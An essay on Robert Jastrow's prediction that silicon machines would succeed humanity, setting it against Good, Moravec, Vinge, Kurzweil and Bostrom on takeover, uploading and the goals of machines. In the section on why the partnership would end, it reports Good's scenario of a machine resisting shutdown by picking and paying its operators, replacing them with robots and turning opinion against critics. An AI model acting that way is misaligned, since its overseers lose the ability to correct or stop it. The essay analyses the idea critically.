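# Robert Jastrow's prediction of silicon successors, and later thinking about superintelligence

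## Jastrow's argument, and the dispute over its evolutionary premise

Robert Jastrow (1925–2008) was an American astrophysicist and popular science writer. From 1977 on, he argued that a more intelligent form of life would follow humanity, as humanity had followed the extinct species *Homo erectus*. He thought this successor would probably be made of silicon instead of flesh and would develop out of the electronic computer, and he welcomed the prospect. His silicon successor is close to what later writers call superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. But superintelligence refers only to ability. Jastrow's further claims, that the successor would be alive and would replace humanity as the most intelligent form of life on Earth, each need a separate argument.

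Jastrow took his doctorate in physics at Columbia University in 1948. *Robert Jastrow* (Arking, 2008) describes his much-noticed 1950 paper on the forces between nuclear particles, his calculations of how the atmosphere affects satellites, and his senior post at the new NASA from 1958. There he founded the Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York in 1961 and ran it for twenty years. The public knew him from books such as *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* and from television, where he appeared on more than 100 CBS programs about space, according to NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008). On machine intelligence he was a well-informed outsider. He used computers daily in his work, and his institute received one of the first large "fourth generation" machines in 1973, but neither obituary lists any research in computing.

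Jastrow first made the argument in his book *Until the Sun Dies* (1977) and in an article adapted from it for *Natural History* the same summer. In 1978, People's Computer Company, a Californian non-profit with a magazine for computer hobbyists, reprinted part of the article as "Post-Human Intelligence". *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, his two-page essay for *Time* that year, is the most compact version of the argument. *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) contains a long history of the brain and a short final part on computers.

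### The argument of the *Time* essay

Jastrow's essay discusses life before intelligence. He reasoned that computers imitate living things better as they grow more complex, and that at some point (he guessed in about fifteen years) nobody will be able to distinguish the copy from the original. He anticipated the objection that computers have no drives or emotions, and answered that programmers can put in drives where they are useful, just as nature did with our ancestors. His example was Arthur Samuel's work on checkers at IBM. Two computers improved by playing each other, but they learned slowly until Samuel made them think out more moves in advance whenever they were losing. After that, by Jastrow's account, they learned very quickly, and one of them went on to beat Samuel and then a champion who had not lost to a human in eight years. This is decent evidence that a programmer can give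 a machine something that works like a motive, but much weaker evidence that the machine is alive.

The main argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Computing power grows exponentially, tenfold every eight years since 1946, with no natural limit in sight.
2. The human brain has stopped growing. Its gross size has not changed in 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring, however well organized.
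3. Life's history shows rising intelligence, so a new species will arise that surpasses humanity.
4. Nothing obliges that species to be flesh and blood. Only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume so, and silicon is the likelier material.

The growth of computers and the standstill of brains are enough to argue that computers will catch up. Let B be the capacity of the brain and C that of today's best computer. If computer capacity grows tenfold every eight years and B stays constant, computers catch up after 8 × log₁₀(B/C) years. The figures in the 1977 article imply a ratio of about ten thousand, which gives 32 years. If Jastrow underestimated the brain by a factor of ten, the answer rises only to 40. This insensitivity to a bad estimate of the brain makes the reasoning attractive, and people who extrapolate exponentials still rely on it. But the forecast can fail if the growth slows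 down, or if capacity turns out to be the wrong thing to measure.

Jastrow did worry about the wrong-measure problem, more in the article that People's Computer Company reprinted than in the essay. A brain runs on 25 watts and fills a tenth of a cubic foot, he wrote, whereas a 1977 computer with the same memory would have needed a billion watts, half the output of the Grand Coulee Dam, and most of the space in the Empire State Building. He thought miniaturization would solve this. He also saw a difference in kind. One brain cell may connect directly to as many as 100,000 others, so recalling one memory brings up many related ones, and he attributed intuition and creative insight to this. Computer memory was more like a wall of pigeonholes, where no thinking took place. He hoped that chips combining memory with logic, then still experimental, would let each memory cell query its neighbors,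 so that computers could also recall things by association.

Even that would give only an empty mind, so Jastrow added schooling. "Programmer-tutors" would spend perhaps twenty years with each machine, filling its memory and drilling its skills, until it resembled a new Ph.D. with strong reasoning and little experience. Much of his argument depends on this easily overlooked step. Exponential growth in hardware does not by itself produce a method of teaching, and Jastrow gave no account of one beyond "a graded series of exercises".

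Jastrow also argued from evolution. In the article he described a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals" and explained it by survival value, since no trait helps an organism more than a flexible response to changing conditions. He thought it unlikely that a trend many millions of years old would stop at exactly the human level. He noted that 90 percent of all forms of life have died out, and that humans might do so too or might survive unchanged as living fossils, like the oyster. But he treated these as possible fates for humans, and expected intelligence to keep rising with or without them. His claim that humanity is "destined" to have a successor rested on this evolutionary trend, because growth in computer memory could not have justified it.

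### Older planets

Jastrow closed the *Time* essay with a second argument, from his own field. He wrote that most planets in the universe are billions of years older than the Earth, so if life is common, most of it must long ago have passed through the stage that humanity is about to enter. Since the highest form of life on Earth a billion years ago was a worm, life on the older planets should be as far beyond us as we are beyond worms, and it is unlikely to have the human shape that films give it. Jastrow repeated the argument years later in *Journey to the Stars*, this time with figures. He gave the age of the universe as 15 billion years and that of the sun as four and a half billion, and concluded that intelligent life elsewhere must on average be at least a billion years ahead of us.

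This argument was probably the more natural one for an astronomer, since it makes the silicon successor an ordinary event in the life of a planet. But it adds very little evidence. Nobody had observed any of these civilizations, and the inference depends on evolution on other planets heading toward intelligence and then toward machines, which is what the first argument was supposed to establish. If intelligence on Earth was a fluke, an extra billion years on another planet may produce many more kinds of simple animals without producing intelligence. The great age of the universe would amplify any tendency toward intelligence, but it isn't evidence that the tendency exists. Jastrow was more careful in *Journey to the Stars* than in the essay. He reported that some astronomers think humanity is alone, and he allowed that life elsewhere could as easily be billions of years behind.

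### Symbiosis, replacement and uploading

Jastrow described three different futures and never explained how they fit together. He borrowed the gentlest from John Kemeny, a computing pioneer and the president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny expected people and computers to live in symbiosis, a union of two living species that depend on each other for survival. People would supply the computers with electricity and spare parts and see to their reproduction, and in return the computers would look after a society too complicated for people to run. In *Time*, Jastrow described this partnership warmly, even devotionally, with the computer as humanity's "salvation", but then dropped the idea in one line: "The partnership will not last very long."

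Jastrow next predicted that computers would keep improving while brains did not, until a new species surpassed and replaced humanity. He was vague about what would happen to people. He ended the 1977 article with a remark by Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, that if we are lucky the machines might decide to keep us as pets.

*The Enchanted Loom* offers at least some humans a way out through mind uploading, the copying or moving of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Jastrow imagined "a bold scientist" who transfers the contents of his mind into a machine and lives there from then on, free of the weakness of the flesh and possibly immortal. He thought this must be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe. Roszak (2000), in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, quotes the passage at length and attacks its assumption that "mind is the essence of being"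 and the body can be discarded.

Symbiosis, replacement and uploading differ in who, if anyone, succeeds humanity. In symbiosis humanity has a partner and no successor, in replacement the successor is somebody else, and in uploading the successors are humans or former humans. Reviewers of *The Enchanted Loom* disagreed about which future it predicted. Kirkus Reviews, writing when the book was published, described a symbiosis in which human and machine brains together seek out older civilizations, while the reviewer for The New York Review of Books took the point to be electronic immortality. Jastrow did not present the three futures as stages in these texts, though they could be arranged that way, with partnership first, then uploading for those who want it and obsolescence for everyone else.

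The timing is no clearer. A few lines after saying that the partnership will be short, Jastrow wrote in *Time* that the new species will take about a million years to evolve, judging by the history of life. He may have meant "not very long" by an astronomer's standards, or that machines will overtake people soon but become a proper species much later. A simpler explanation is that he was using two timescales, one from biology and one from computing. A million years is about right for large changes in a primate brain, but it cannot describe the growth of computers. At tenfold every eight years, they would go through 125,000 tenfold increases in that time, and no physical quantity can grow that much. If the million years refers to something else, Jastrow did not say what.

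### What the successors would value

Richard Ballad interviewed Jastrow for *Penthouse*, also in 1978, and asked him questions that the essay doesn't address. The Afflictor blog post *I Say That Computers ... Are a Newly Emerging Form of Life* reprints several of the exchanges. Jastrow said that silicon beings would have no human emotions, because ours are left over from the African savannah, where they helped our ancestors survive, but that they might have other emotions. He thought their pleasures could resemble our delight in music, art and design, with "aesthetic perceptions far beyond our imagining". He also thought they would search for order and harmony in the universe, and that curiosity might drive them.

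The picture is appealing, but the tastes Jastrow gave these machines look a lot like those of a theoretical physicist, and he gave no reason why a machine should have them and not others. His own account of the checkers program suggests that a machine has whatever drive its programmer finds useful, which in that case was the drive to win. Jastrow also seems not to have noticed that he was taking a side in a separate dispute over whether great intelligence brings good values with it.

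When asked whether humans would die out like the dodo, Jastrow returned to the idea of symbiosis, in which people might go on serving the silicon brain while it served them. He agreed that the computer beings would triumph in the end, though without a war, as the mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs. He called it "the next stage of perfection". He meant the comparison to reassure, even though the dinosaurs died out. It also fits his thesis poorly, because most geologists now blame an asteroid impact for the end of the dinosaurs. The mammals' chance came from that catastrophe and had little to do with superior brains.

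### The paleontologist's reply

The most searching contemporary criticism was a long review of *The Enchanted Loom* in *The New York Review of Books* in April 1982. The reviewer was a paleontologist, a native New Yorker then living in Boston, and in all likelihood Stephen Jay Gould of Harvard University. Gould made the same argument in many other places and was still reviewing for the magazine in 2001 (*The Man Who Set the Clock Back*).

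The reviewer liked the part about computers. If brains reach human ability mainly by having more neurons and connections, then a machine with enough parts might reach it too, and the old obstacle was the size of the parts. Adding circuitry could also change what a machine does, because systems can absorb change up to a threshold and then change state, as water does when it boils. The reviewer did not accept everything Jastrow wrote about merging minds with machines but found this part "conceivably correct in outline", adding that it took up fewer than thirty pages and that others had said it before. The reviewer objected to the rest of the book, in which Jastrow presented the computer as the outcome of a steady climb since the origin of life.

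According to one objection, even if intelligence has risen throughout the history of life, that rise predicts nothing about machines. Organisms change through reproduction with error and natural selection, and "computers do not breed", so whatever direction this process gives to life does not carry over to industry. Jastrow could have answered that engineers do the breeding, as in Kemeny's symbiosis, where people arrange the computers' reproduction. But he would then have conceded the objection, because if engineers and their customers decide which machines get built, the direction of change depends on what those people want and can afford, not on any trend in the fossil record.

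The other objection is that evolution shows no general climb toward intelligence. Most multicellular animals are insects, which flourish without getting any cleverer, and every human gut holds more *E. coli* bacteria than the Earth holds people. "Life is a ramifying bush with millions of branches, not a ladder." Darwin could find no innate tendency to progressive development. Jastrow might reply that he meant only the branch that leads to humans, as his phrase "the higher animals" suggests. But the reviewer argued that the branches leading to aardvarks and anchovies are just as long, and that only vanity makes ours the main one. Looking only at our branch is also a familiar statistical mistake, because anyone who picks the most intelligent species alive and traces its ancestry will see intelligence rise, just as a lottery winner's family history will seem to lead up to wealth.

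The reviewer found no smooth ascent even on that single branch. For the first five-sixths of life's history, the only organisms were bacteria and blue-green algae, which changed little in appearance. Jastrow described this period as one of "invisible progress". He also wrote that the monkey's story was complete while the ape went on evolving. But monkeys are the most successful primates, with more than a hundred species compared with about five species of apes, and one small monkey, the talapoin, has a larger brain for its body weight than any ape. The outcome would also have been entirely different if the primates had died in the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, or if the dinosaurs had survived it.

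The reviewer also listed plain errors, including on the fins of the first fishes, and saw a theological motive. Jastrow had asked whether a history with such a clear direction could be undirected, and had described Darwin's theory as one of chance alone. The reviewer called this a basic misunderstanding, because mutation is random but natural selection, which determines which mutations last, is not. Other readers had noticed the same leaning. In *After the Big Bang*, a review of *Until the Sun Dies*, the Dartmouth astronomer Mook (1978) objected to a "tone of certainty" where Jastrow linked cosmology to religious thought. Kirkus Reviews found that he leaned toward a purposive view of evolution while declaring himself an agnostic, and that he presented as fact many points that specialists still disputed. The Kirkus reviewer wished for "more facts and less fancy", and was also less enthusiastic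 about the computers than the paleontologist was, calling the coming symbiosis a "very iffy prospect".

Part of the trend can be defended. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, a chapter first published in 1995, Gould (2001) wrote, "There is no progress in evolution." But according to Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), an essay by one of Gould's critics, Gould allowed in the book *Full House* (1996) that the complexity of the most complex species may tend to grow, while insisting that the growth is random. The 1982 review had already sketched how this can happen with body size. If the first members of a group are small, their descendants have more room to grow than to shrink, so undirected change will produce some larger descendants and the maximum size will tend to rise. The same may hold for brains. Jastrow can then still observe that the most intelligent animal alive has tended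 to be more intelligent as time went on, but he can't claim that a force drives this trend, so he has no reason to call a still more intelligent successor destined.

### The argument without the trend

Jastrow's hardware argument is about as strong without the evolutionary premise. Computers improve and brains do not, so machines will eventually exceed people if the improvement continues and if enough circuitry, suitably taught, amounts to intelligence. Neither condition depends on the fossil record. In the same 1978 issue of the magazine from People's Computer Company, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov made a simpler argument for human-level machines. He argued that the brain has a finite number of cells of finite complexity in a finite arrangement, and that a computer with equally many equally complex cells in an equally complex arrangement will do whatever a brain can do. His argument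 concerns only what is possible, not when it will happen, and a paleontologist can easily accept it. The 1982 reviewer more or less accepted it, and preferred to call the passage from carbon to silicon a true break in the Earth's history.

Biology still gives Jastrow's argument some support, though less than he wanted. Evolution, which has no foresight, produced one brain capable of physics under tight limits on skull size and energy supply. It would be surprising if no physical system could think better than that brain.

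Superior intelligence does not entail succession. Humans are vastly more intelligent than *E. coli* and have not replaced it. For a silicon successor to take humanity's place, the machines would have to stop depending on people for their power, spare parts and reproduction, or people would have to hand over control of these things. The *Time* essay relied instead on the trend, arguing that new species surpass old ones and so this one would too. Without the trend, the essay gives no reason why Kemeny's partnership, in which people still build every computer, will not last.

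## Comparison with Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Four other writers are better known than Jastrow for expecting machines to overtake people. I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War. Hans Moravec worked on robots at Stanford University and then at Carnegie Mellon. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics in San Diego and wrote science fiction, and Ray Kurzweil invented reading and speech-recognition machines. They differ from Jastrow and from each other on what makes the machines improve, how quickly people fall behind and what happens to people afterwards. There is very little evidence that any of them drew on his work.

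### Who cited Jastrow

Of the critics, Roszak gave Jastrow the most prominent place, counting him "among the first to predict the advent of disembodied intelligence". That claim of priority is doubtful. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors in their machines, and Moravec described mind uploading in detail three years before *The Enchanted Loom* came out.

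Roszak cared more about the premise he was attacking, that a person is only a mind. He traced it to Pythagoras and Plato, who saw mathematics as the purest form of immortal existence, and to Descartes, who separated the calculating mind from the corruptible body. Roszak saw the same old wish to escape the body in people's hopes for the computer. He thought Jastrow took "I think, therefore I am" literally, to mean that I survive if a machine can simulate my thinking brain. This history mostly explains why the idea appeals to people, but doesn't show that it is false. Roszak did, however, find a real gap in Jastrow's argument, since Jastrow needed the premise and never argued for it. The gap affects only uploading, because the prediction of a silicon successor that was never human doesn't depend on the premise.

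Historians of these ideas have tended to leave Jastrow out. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists early ideas about AI from Butler up to 1993 and does not include him. But the list covers only significant new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and it excludes work that merely argued that AI is possible or tried to predict its arrival. Jastrow wrote about those two subjects, did not expect a catastrophe, and proposed the idea of succession more than a century after Butler. His absence from the list therefore doesn't show whether AI researchers had read him.

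Jastrow's absence from *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) is a little more telling. The paper sketches the history of popular science that hopes people will escape death by moving into machines, and *The Enchanted Loom* fits that description well. It credits Moravec with the main ideas, starting in 1978, and Kurzweil with popularizing them. But the history fills only about a page of an introduction to other people's essays, so it is weak evidence of who had read whom.

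The later writers' references are better evidence. Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, cited Good and Moravec but not Jastrow. The *Time* essay would have been a good example where he remarked that recognition of the coming change had spread through the 1960s, '70s and '80s, but he cited a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, a story by Greg Bear and two pieces of his own. Kurzweil also listed Good and Moravec but not Jastrow in the long bibliography of a 1999 book. Moravec's references are a poor guide to his sources. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, read the manuscript of Moravec's book *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. He complained in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) that the references were incomplete and that readers needed to be able to track down other people's ideas.

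### What makes the machines improve

Good contributed the idea of a feedback loop in machine design. In 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser quoted, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. He made the argument more precise in 1965 by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He called this an intelligence explosion, and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

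A simple calculation shows how much the loop could matter. At Jastrow's rate of one tenfold improvement every eight years, human engineers would take forty years to make five. Suppose instead that machines take over the design work after the first improvement, and that each generation designs the next in half the time its own design took. The five improvements would then take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ = 15½ years, and the total would never reach sixteen however many more followed. Real machines would reach physical limits before then.

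But the halving of the time each step takes is an assumption. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the one before, the designers' greater intelligence only offsets the greater difficulty, every step takes eight years again, and progress follows Jastrow's curve. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but his argument shows only that a machine could design a better machine, not that the improvements would come faster and faster.

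Jastrow described exponential growth in computers, but not Good's loop of machines designing better machines. He said of computers in a *Penthouse* exchange that Afflictor reprints, "We take care of their reproduction for them." In *Time* he used a term very close to Good's, writing that "ultra-intelligent machines" would soon be working with our best minds. He did not name Good, and he seems to have meant something weaker. He described a partnership in which people supply the intuition and machines the brute reasoning power. A machine that met Good's definition would also be better than people at intuition, and would not need their help.

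Moravec was Jastrow's contemporary and not simply his heir, since both were publishing on the subject in 1978. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) extrapolated the falling cost of computing, much as Jastrow did. Moravec also expected multitudes of cheap machines to work as programmers and engineers on their own hardware and software, making each generation smarter and cheaper. He could point to the beginnings of this, because engineers already used computers to design every new integrated circuit.

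Kurzweil was closest to Jastrow in putting living things and computers on one curve. Kurzweil (1991), in *Machine Intelligence*, called computers a new form of intelligence and the "most recent branch of evolution". In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he explained the curve by a law of accelerating returns, under which key events happen more and more often because each advance supplies better tools for the next. Anyone can check the technological half of the curve against the price and performance of computers. The biological half has the same problem as Jastrow's trend toward intelligence, because somebody has to choose the key events, and a list that runs from the first cells to the computer follows only one of the many branches of life. Recent events will also look more frequent because we know more about them.

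### How soon, and how fast afterwards

Moravec went furthest in working out how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain. In one of two methods he used in 1978, he defined computing power, in bits per second, as log₂(N)/t, where N is the number of states a device can move to next and t is the time the move takes. The PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, had a computing power of about 10 million bits per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. That is four million times the PDP-10's figure, though Moravec called the ratio "about a million".

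Moravec's other method started from the retina, because biologists understand it fairly well and programmers had written software that does similar work. A typical computer took about two minutes to imitate one simple retinal operation, and Moravec reckoned that the visual cortex does the equivalent of 10,000 of these a second. He concluded that computer vision was 100,000 times too slow, and that the figure for the whole brain was a million, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. However, he mistakenly converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. The corrected ratio for the whole brain is about 12 million.

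The mistake hardly affects the forecast, because Moravec assumed that the cost of computing would fall tenfold every five years. At that rate, a twelvefold error moves the date by less than six years. Ten million dollars could already buy a computer a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10, which by his figures left a ten-thousandfold gap. He expected a machine at that price to close the gap within twenty years. Jastrow assumed slower growth, so his forecast allowed 32 years for a gap of the same size.

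Moravec's later predictions put the date further in the future. In *Mind Children* (1988), he allowed forty years for robots to reach what he called human equivalence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he redid the retina calculation. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected computers of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

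Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose machine running at 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but the check is loose because he had no independent measurement of it.

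The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, thought that we know too little about what the parts of the brain do to put much trust in such extrapolations. He also disliked the idea of equivalence between computers and nervous systems, arguing that a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does would have to be enormously superior to the spider in other ways. And he doubted that thinking is computation. If it isn't, no amount of computer hardware would be enough to reproduce it.

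Even if thinking is computation, somebody has to write the programs. Moravec argued in 1978 that this would be easier than some people guessed, because evolution had produced fairly high intelligence several times, in octopuses and squid, in birds and in mammals. This is a better use of evolution than Jastrow's, because it doesn't assume an upward trend or trace only our own ancestors. The octopus's line and ours separated before either had a brain. The argument shows little about human-level intelligence, though, which octopuses have not reached. Moravec then added a much weaker argument. The first neurons, worms, simple vertebrates and humans appeared at intervals of about 300 million years. He matched the first three with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, which put truly smart machines at 2010. But he chose the milestones himself, and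 nothing connects the two series.

Jastrow expected tutors to spend perhaps twenty years schooling each computer, but with Moravec's approach the schooling would have to succeed only once. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that animals have to learn one at a time, while an engineer can copy what one robot has learned into any number of others.

Vinge gave the most careful date, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the hardware trend, for which he cited Moravec. He also reported that experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about the gap between computers and the brain. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought hardware might be ten billion times too weak. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that computers would exceed the brain's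 memory and computing ability by 2020, according to the publisher's description in WorldCat. He later settled on 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Jastrow's forecast that computers would begin to match the brain in the 1990s is early but otherwise unremarkable beside those of the other four. None of them shares his next claim, that the new species would take about a million years to evolve. Vinge did write that developments once expected only in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. But the phrase is a common way of saying "practically never", and nothing in his essay suggests that he had Jastrow in mind.

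Vinge explained why machines need not develop on a biological timescale. He argued that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that did the imagining would be faster still.

Vinge used the word "singularity" because he thought our models of the world would stop working once superhuman intelligence arrived. He used "weakly superhuman" for a human-like mind that only ran faster. He expected the stronger kind to differ from us as we differ from dogs, and he doubted that even a thousand years of thinking, run at high speed, would give a dog any human insight. If he was right, Jastrow could not have known that the successors would enjoy music and search for order in the universe. Vinge himself did not strictly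 follow this reasoning, since he went on to describe minds that copy, merge and resize themselves.

### Why the partnership would end

Jastrow's essay gave no reason beyond the evolutionary trend for the partnership between people and computers to end. Moravec gave one in his 1978 article. He argued that machines as clever as people would cost less to produce and maintain, would work tirelessly, and could live in space, where people need a massive life-support system. He called them "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". He imagined robot factories in the asteroids that build more robots, with the number of machines per person rising until space industry needs no people. Machines that reproduce in this way would no longer depend on people, and Kemeny's symbiosis required that dependence.

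Moravec then asked why anybody would allow this. His answer, which he repeated in *Mind Children*, was that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Societies compete, and those that automate become richer and stronger. If the United States stopped alone, he wrote in 1978, it would fall to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. If all of humanity stopped, sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would destroy a civilization too weak to deal with it.

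Competition is an obstacle for a country that wants to stop alone. It would no longer be one if the rivals could agree to stop together, but Moravec dismissed that possibility as an "evil and unlikely miracle" without much argument. The point about disasters is weaker, because it only gives a reason to have very capable machines before the next large asteroid arrives, and there may well be time to build them slowly before then.

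Vinge made the competitive argument even more strongly. He wrote that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

Good came to a similar view late in life. His 1965 paper opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." People who quote him often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. By 1970 he was explaining why an off switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, replace them with robots and turn public opinion against its critics. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat describes a short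 autobiography that Good wrote for an award in 1998 and never read aloud. In it Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make a takeover impossible to prevent.

Good, Moravec and Vinge all explained the loss of human control by rivalry among humans, whereas Jastrow relied on a law of life. The rivalry explanation is stronger because we can observe firms and armies competing, and it does not require believing that evolution has a direction.

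### What happens to people

Jastrow left open whether humanity would end up as partner, predecessor or passenger, and he gave uploading only a few sentences. In 1978 Moravec described it as a step-by-step operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. It writes a program that models the clump and runs it on a nearby computer, which is wired to receive the same inputs as the clump. The patient can press a button to switch between the real clump and the simulated one. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump. At the end the whole mind runs on the computer, and the patient has stayed conscious throughout.

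The gradual procedure is meant to answer the suspicion that uploading makes a copy while the original dies. Penrose thought it failed. A patient might not notice the loss of one small part of the brain, and as more disappears there is less of the patient left to notice, so awareness could fade without alarm. The button doesn't settle this, because if the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will report no difference whether or not any experience is missing. The test can confirm only that behavior stays the same, so Moravec needed a further premise, that a person is a pattern which can move from one material to another. He called this the "pattern-identity position", and it is close to the premise Roszak attacked in Jastrow. Brad Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* in *The New Yorker*, complained that Moravec took it for granted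 that the mind is a kind of machine.

Vinge was much gloomier. He thought humanity might become physically extinct, and that this was not necessarily the worst outcome. The best he could imagine was that people would become their own successors, but even then he wondered how much a mind that kept growing for thousands of years would still feel for the person it had once been. Kurzweil expected people and computers to merge, with information flowing directly into people's brains about ten years after computers overtook them. This resembles Kemeny's symbiosis, except that the computer would be inside the human partner.

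Of the four, Kurzweil is closest to Jastrow on the cause of the change, since both treated the computer as the latest product of a process that began with life. Moravec's 1978 view is closest on speed up to the point where machines match people, since he also expected the hardware for that by about the end of the century. Moravec is also closest on the fate of humans. He and Jastrow both expected machines to leave humanity behind and offered uploading as a way out. Unlike Jastrow, Moravec explained how these ideas fit together. Machines would outclass anyone who kept a biological brain, and people who did not want to be left behind could upload.

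## Whether a machine successor would be worth having

Jastrow called the triumph of the computer beings "the next stage of perfection". But his arguments, even if they all succeed, show only that the successor would be more capable than people. To welcome it, he also had to assume that it would have a life worth valuing, which requires that it have experiences and care about things worth caring about.

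Writers on machine succession often fail to distinguish between the claims that it will happen, that nobody can stop it, and that it would be good. The first two could be true without the third. Late in life, I. J. Good expected a machine takeover and thought that nobody could prevent it, but he dreaded it. Jastrow claimed that succession would happen and that it would be good. He implied that nobody could stop it, with words like "destined", but never discussed whether anyone might try. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay on Moravec, Kurzweil and other "extinctionists", also separates the claim that machines will replace people from the claim that they should.

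Good raised the worry about value before Jastrow's essay, in a 1970 passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He imagined that machines had taken over and humans had died out. The machines would go on running an intricate society, but to no apparent purpose, since nobody would be left to take an interest in it. If the machines weren't conscious, he wrote, the result would be "only a zombie world". He thought many human societies had been worse, because most people in them had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He put the value of such societies below zero and that of the zombie world at exactly zero. Jastrow's essay has no comparable discussion, and its checkers example concerns only how a program behaves.

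### Intelligence and goals

Jastrow's confidence in the successors' tastes makes sense if great intelligence brings good values with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it need not. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan needs a goal to rank the plans by, but it can serve any goal. If Samuel had reversed the sign of the score his checkers program used to rank moves, the same search would have looked for ways to lose. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thought an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one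 with human values. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. This contradicts many people's first reaction, which is that a clever enough mind would work out what is truly good and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, and if he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still not act on it. Bostrom argued that the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because the machine might have other desires that outweigh any motivation those truths gave it, or it might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of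 a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but observed that such a man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Engineers choose how to train a machine, and training it on human writing and human approval makes some goals more likely than others. But Jastrow gave little reason for optimism beyond the successors' intelligence, and if an intelligent machine could have bad goals, its intelligence alone doesn't justify that optimism. The thesis is a weaker objection to his idea of uploading, because a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although Bostrom warned that the copying,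 or later improvements, could corrupt them.

Jastrow's guess that the successors would be curious holds up better than his guess that they would love beauty. Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals will share some intermediate goals, such as survival. Knowledge is useful for nearly any goal, so nearly any superintelligence would have reason to study the universe. One whose only final goal was to count grains of sand would study it only as far as that helped it count.

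### What competition might select for

Jastrow could have replied that evolution has produced richer and richer minds so far, and that we can trust it to continue. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, called this confidence the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and objected that the record may be luck. Even if life died out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began before anyone could wonder about it, everybody who did wonder would live on one of the lucky planets and look back on a long history of progress. So we can't judge from our own history how reliable the progress was. The objection also applies to Jastrow's argument about older planets, since he inferred what happens on them from the one planet where he was bound to find intelligent life.

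Most of the paper is about a different possibility, that evolution keeps producing more complex and more capable things and we lose everything we value anyway. In one scenario, people have uploaded themselves and can copy and trade parts of minds. It becomes cheaper to rent a module for arithmetic than to know arithmetic, and later the same is true of putting thoughts into words and making decisions. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, are outcompeted. In the end there may be no minds of a human kind left, only modules and vast assemblies of modules. We don't usually think that a corporation feels anything beyond what its employees feel, and the same might be true of these assemblies. Bostrom called the result "an uninhabited society", with enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He agreed with Jastrow that it makes no basic moral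 difference what a mind is made of, so he did not object to silicon itself.

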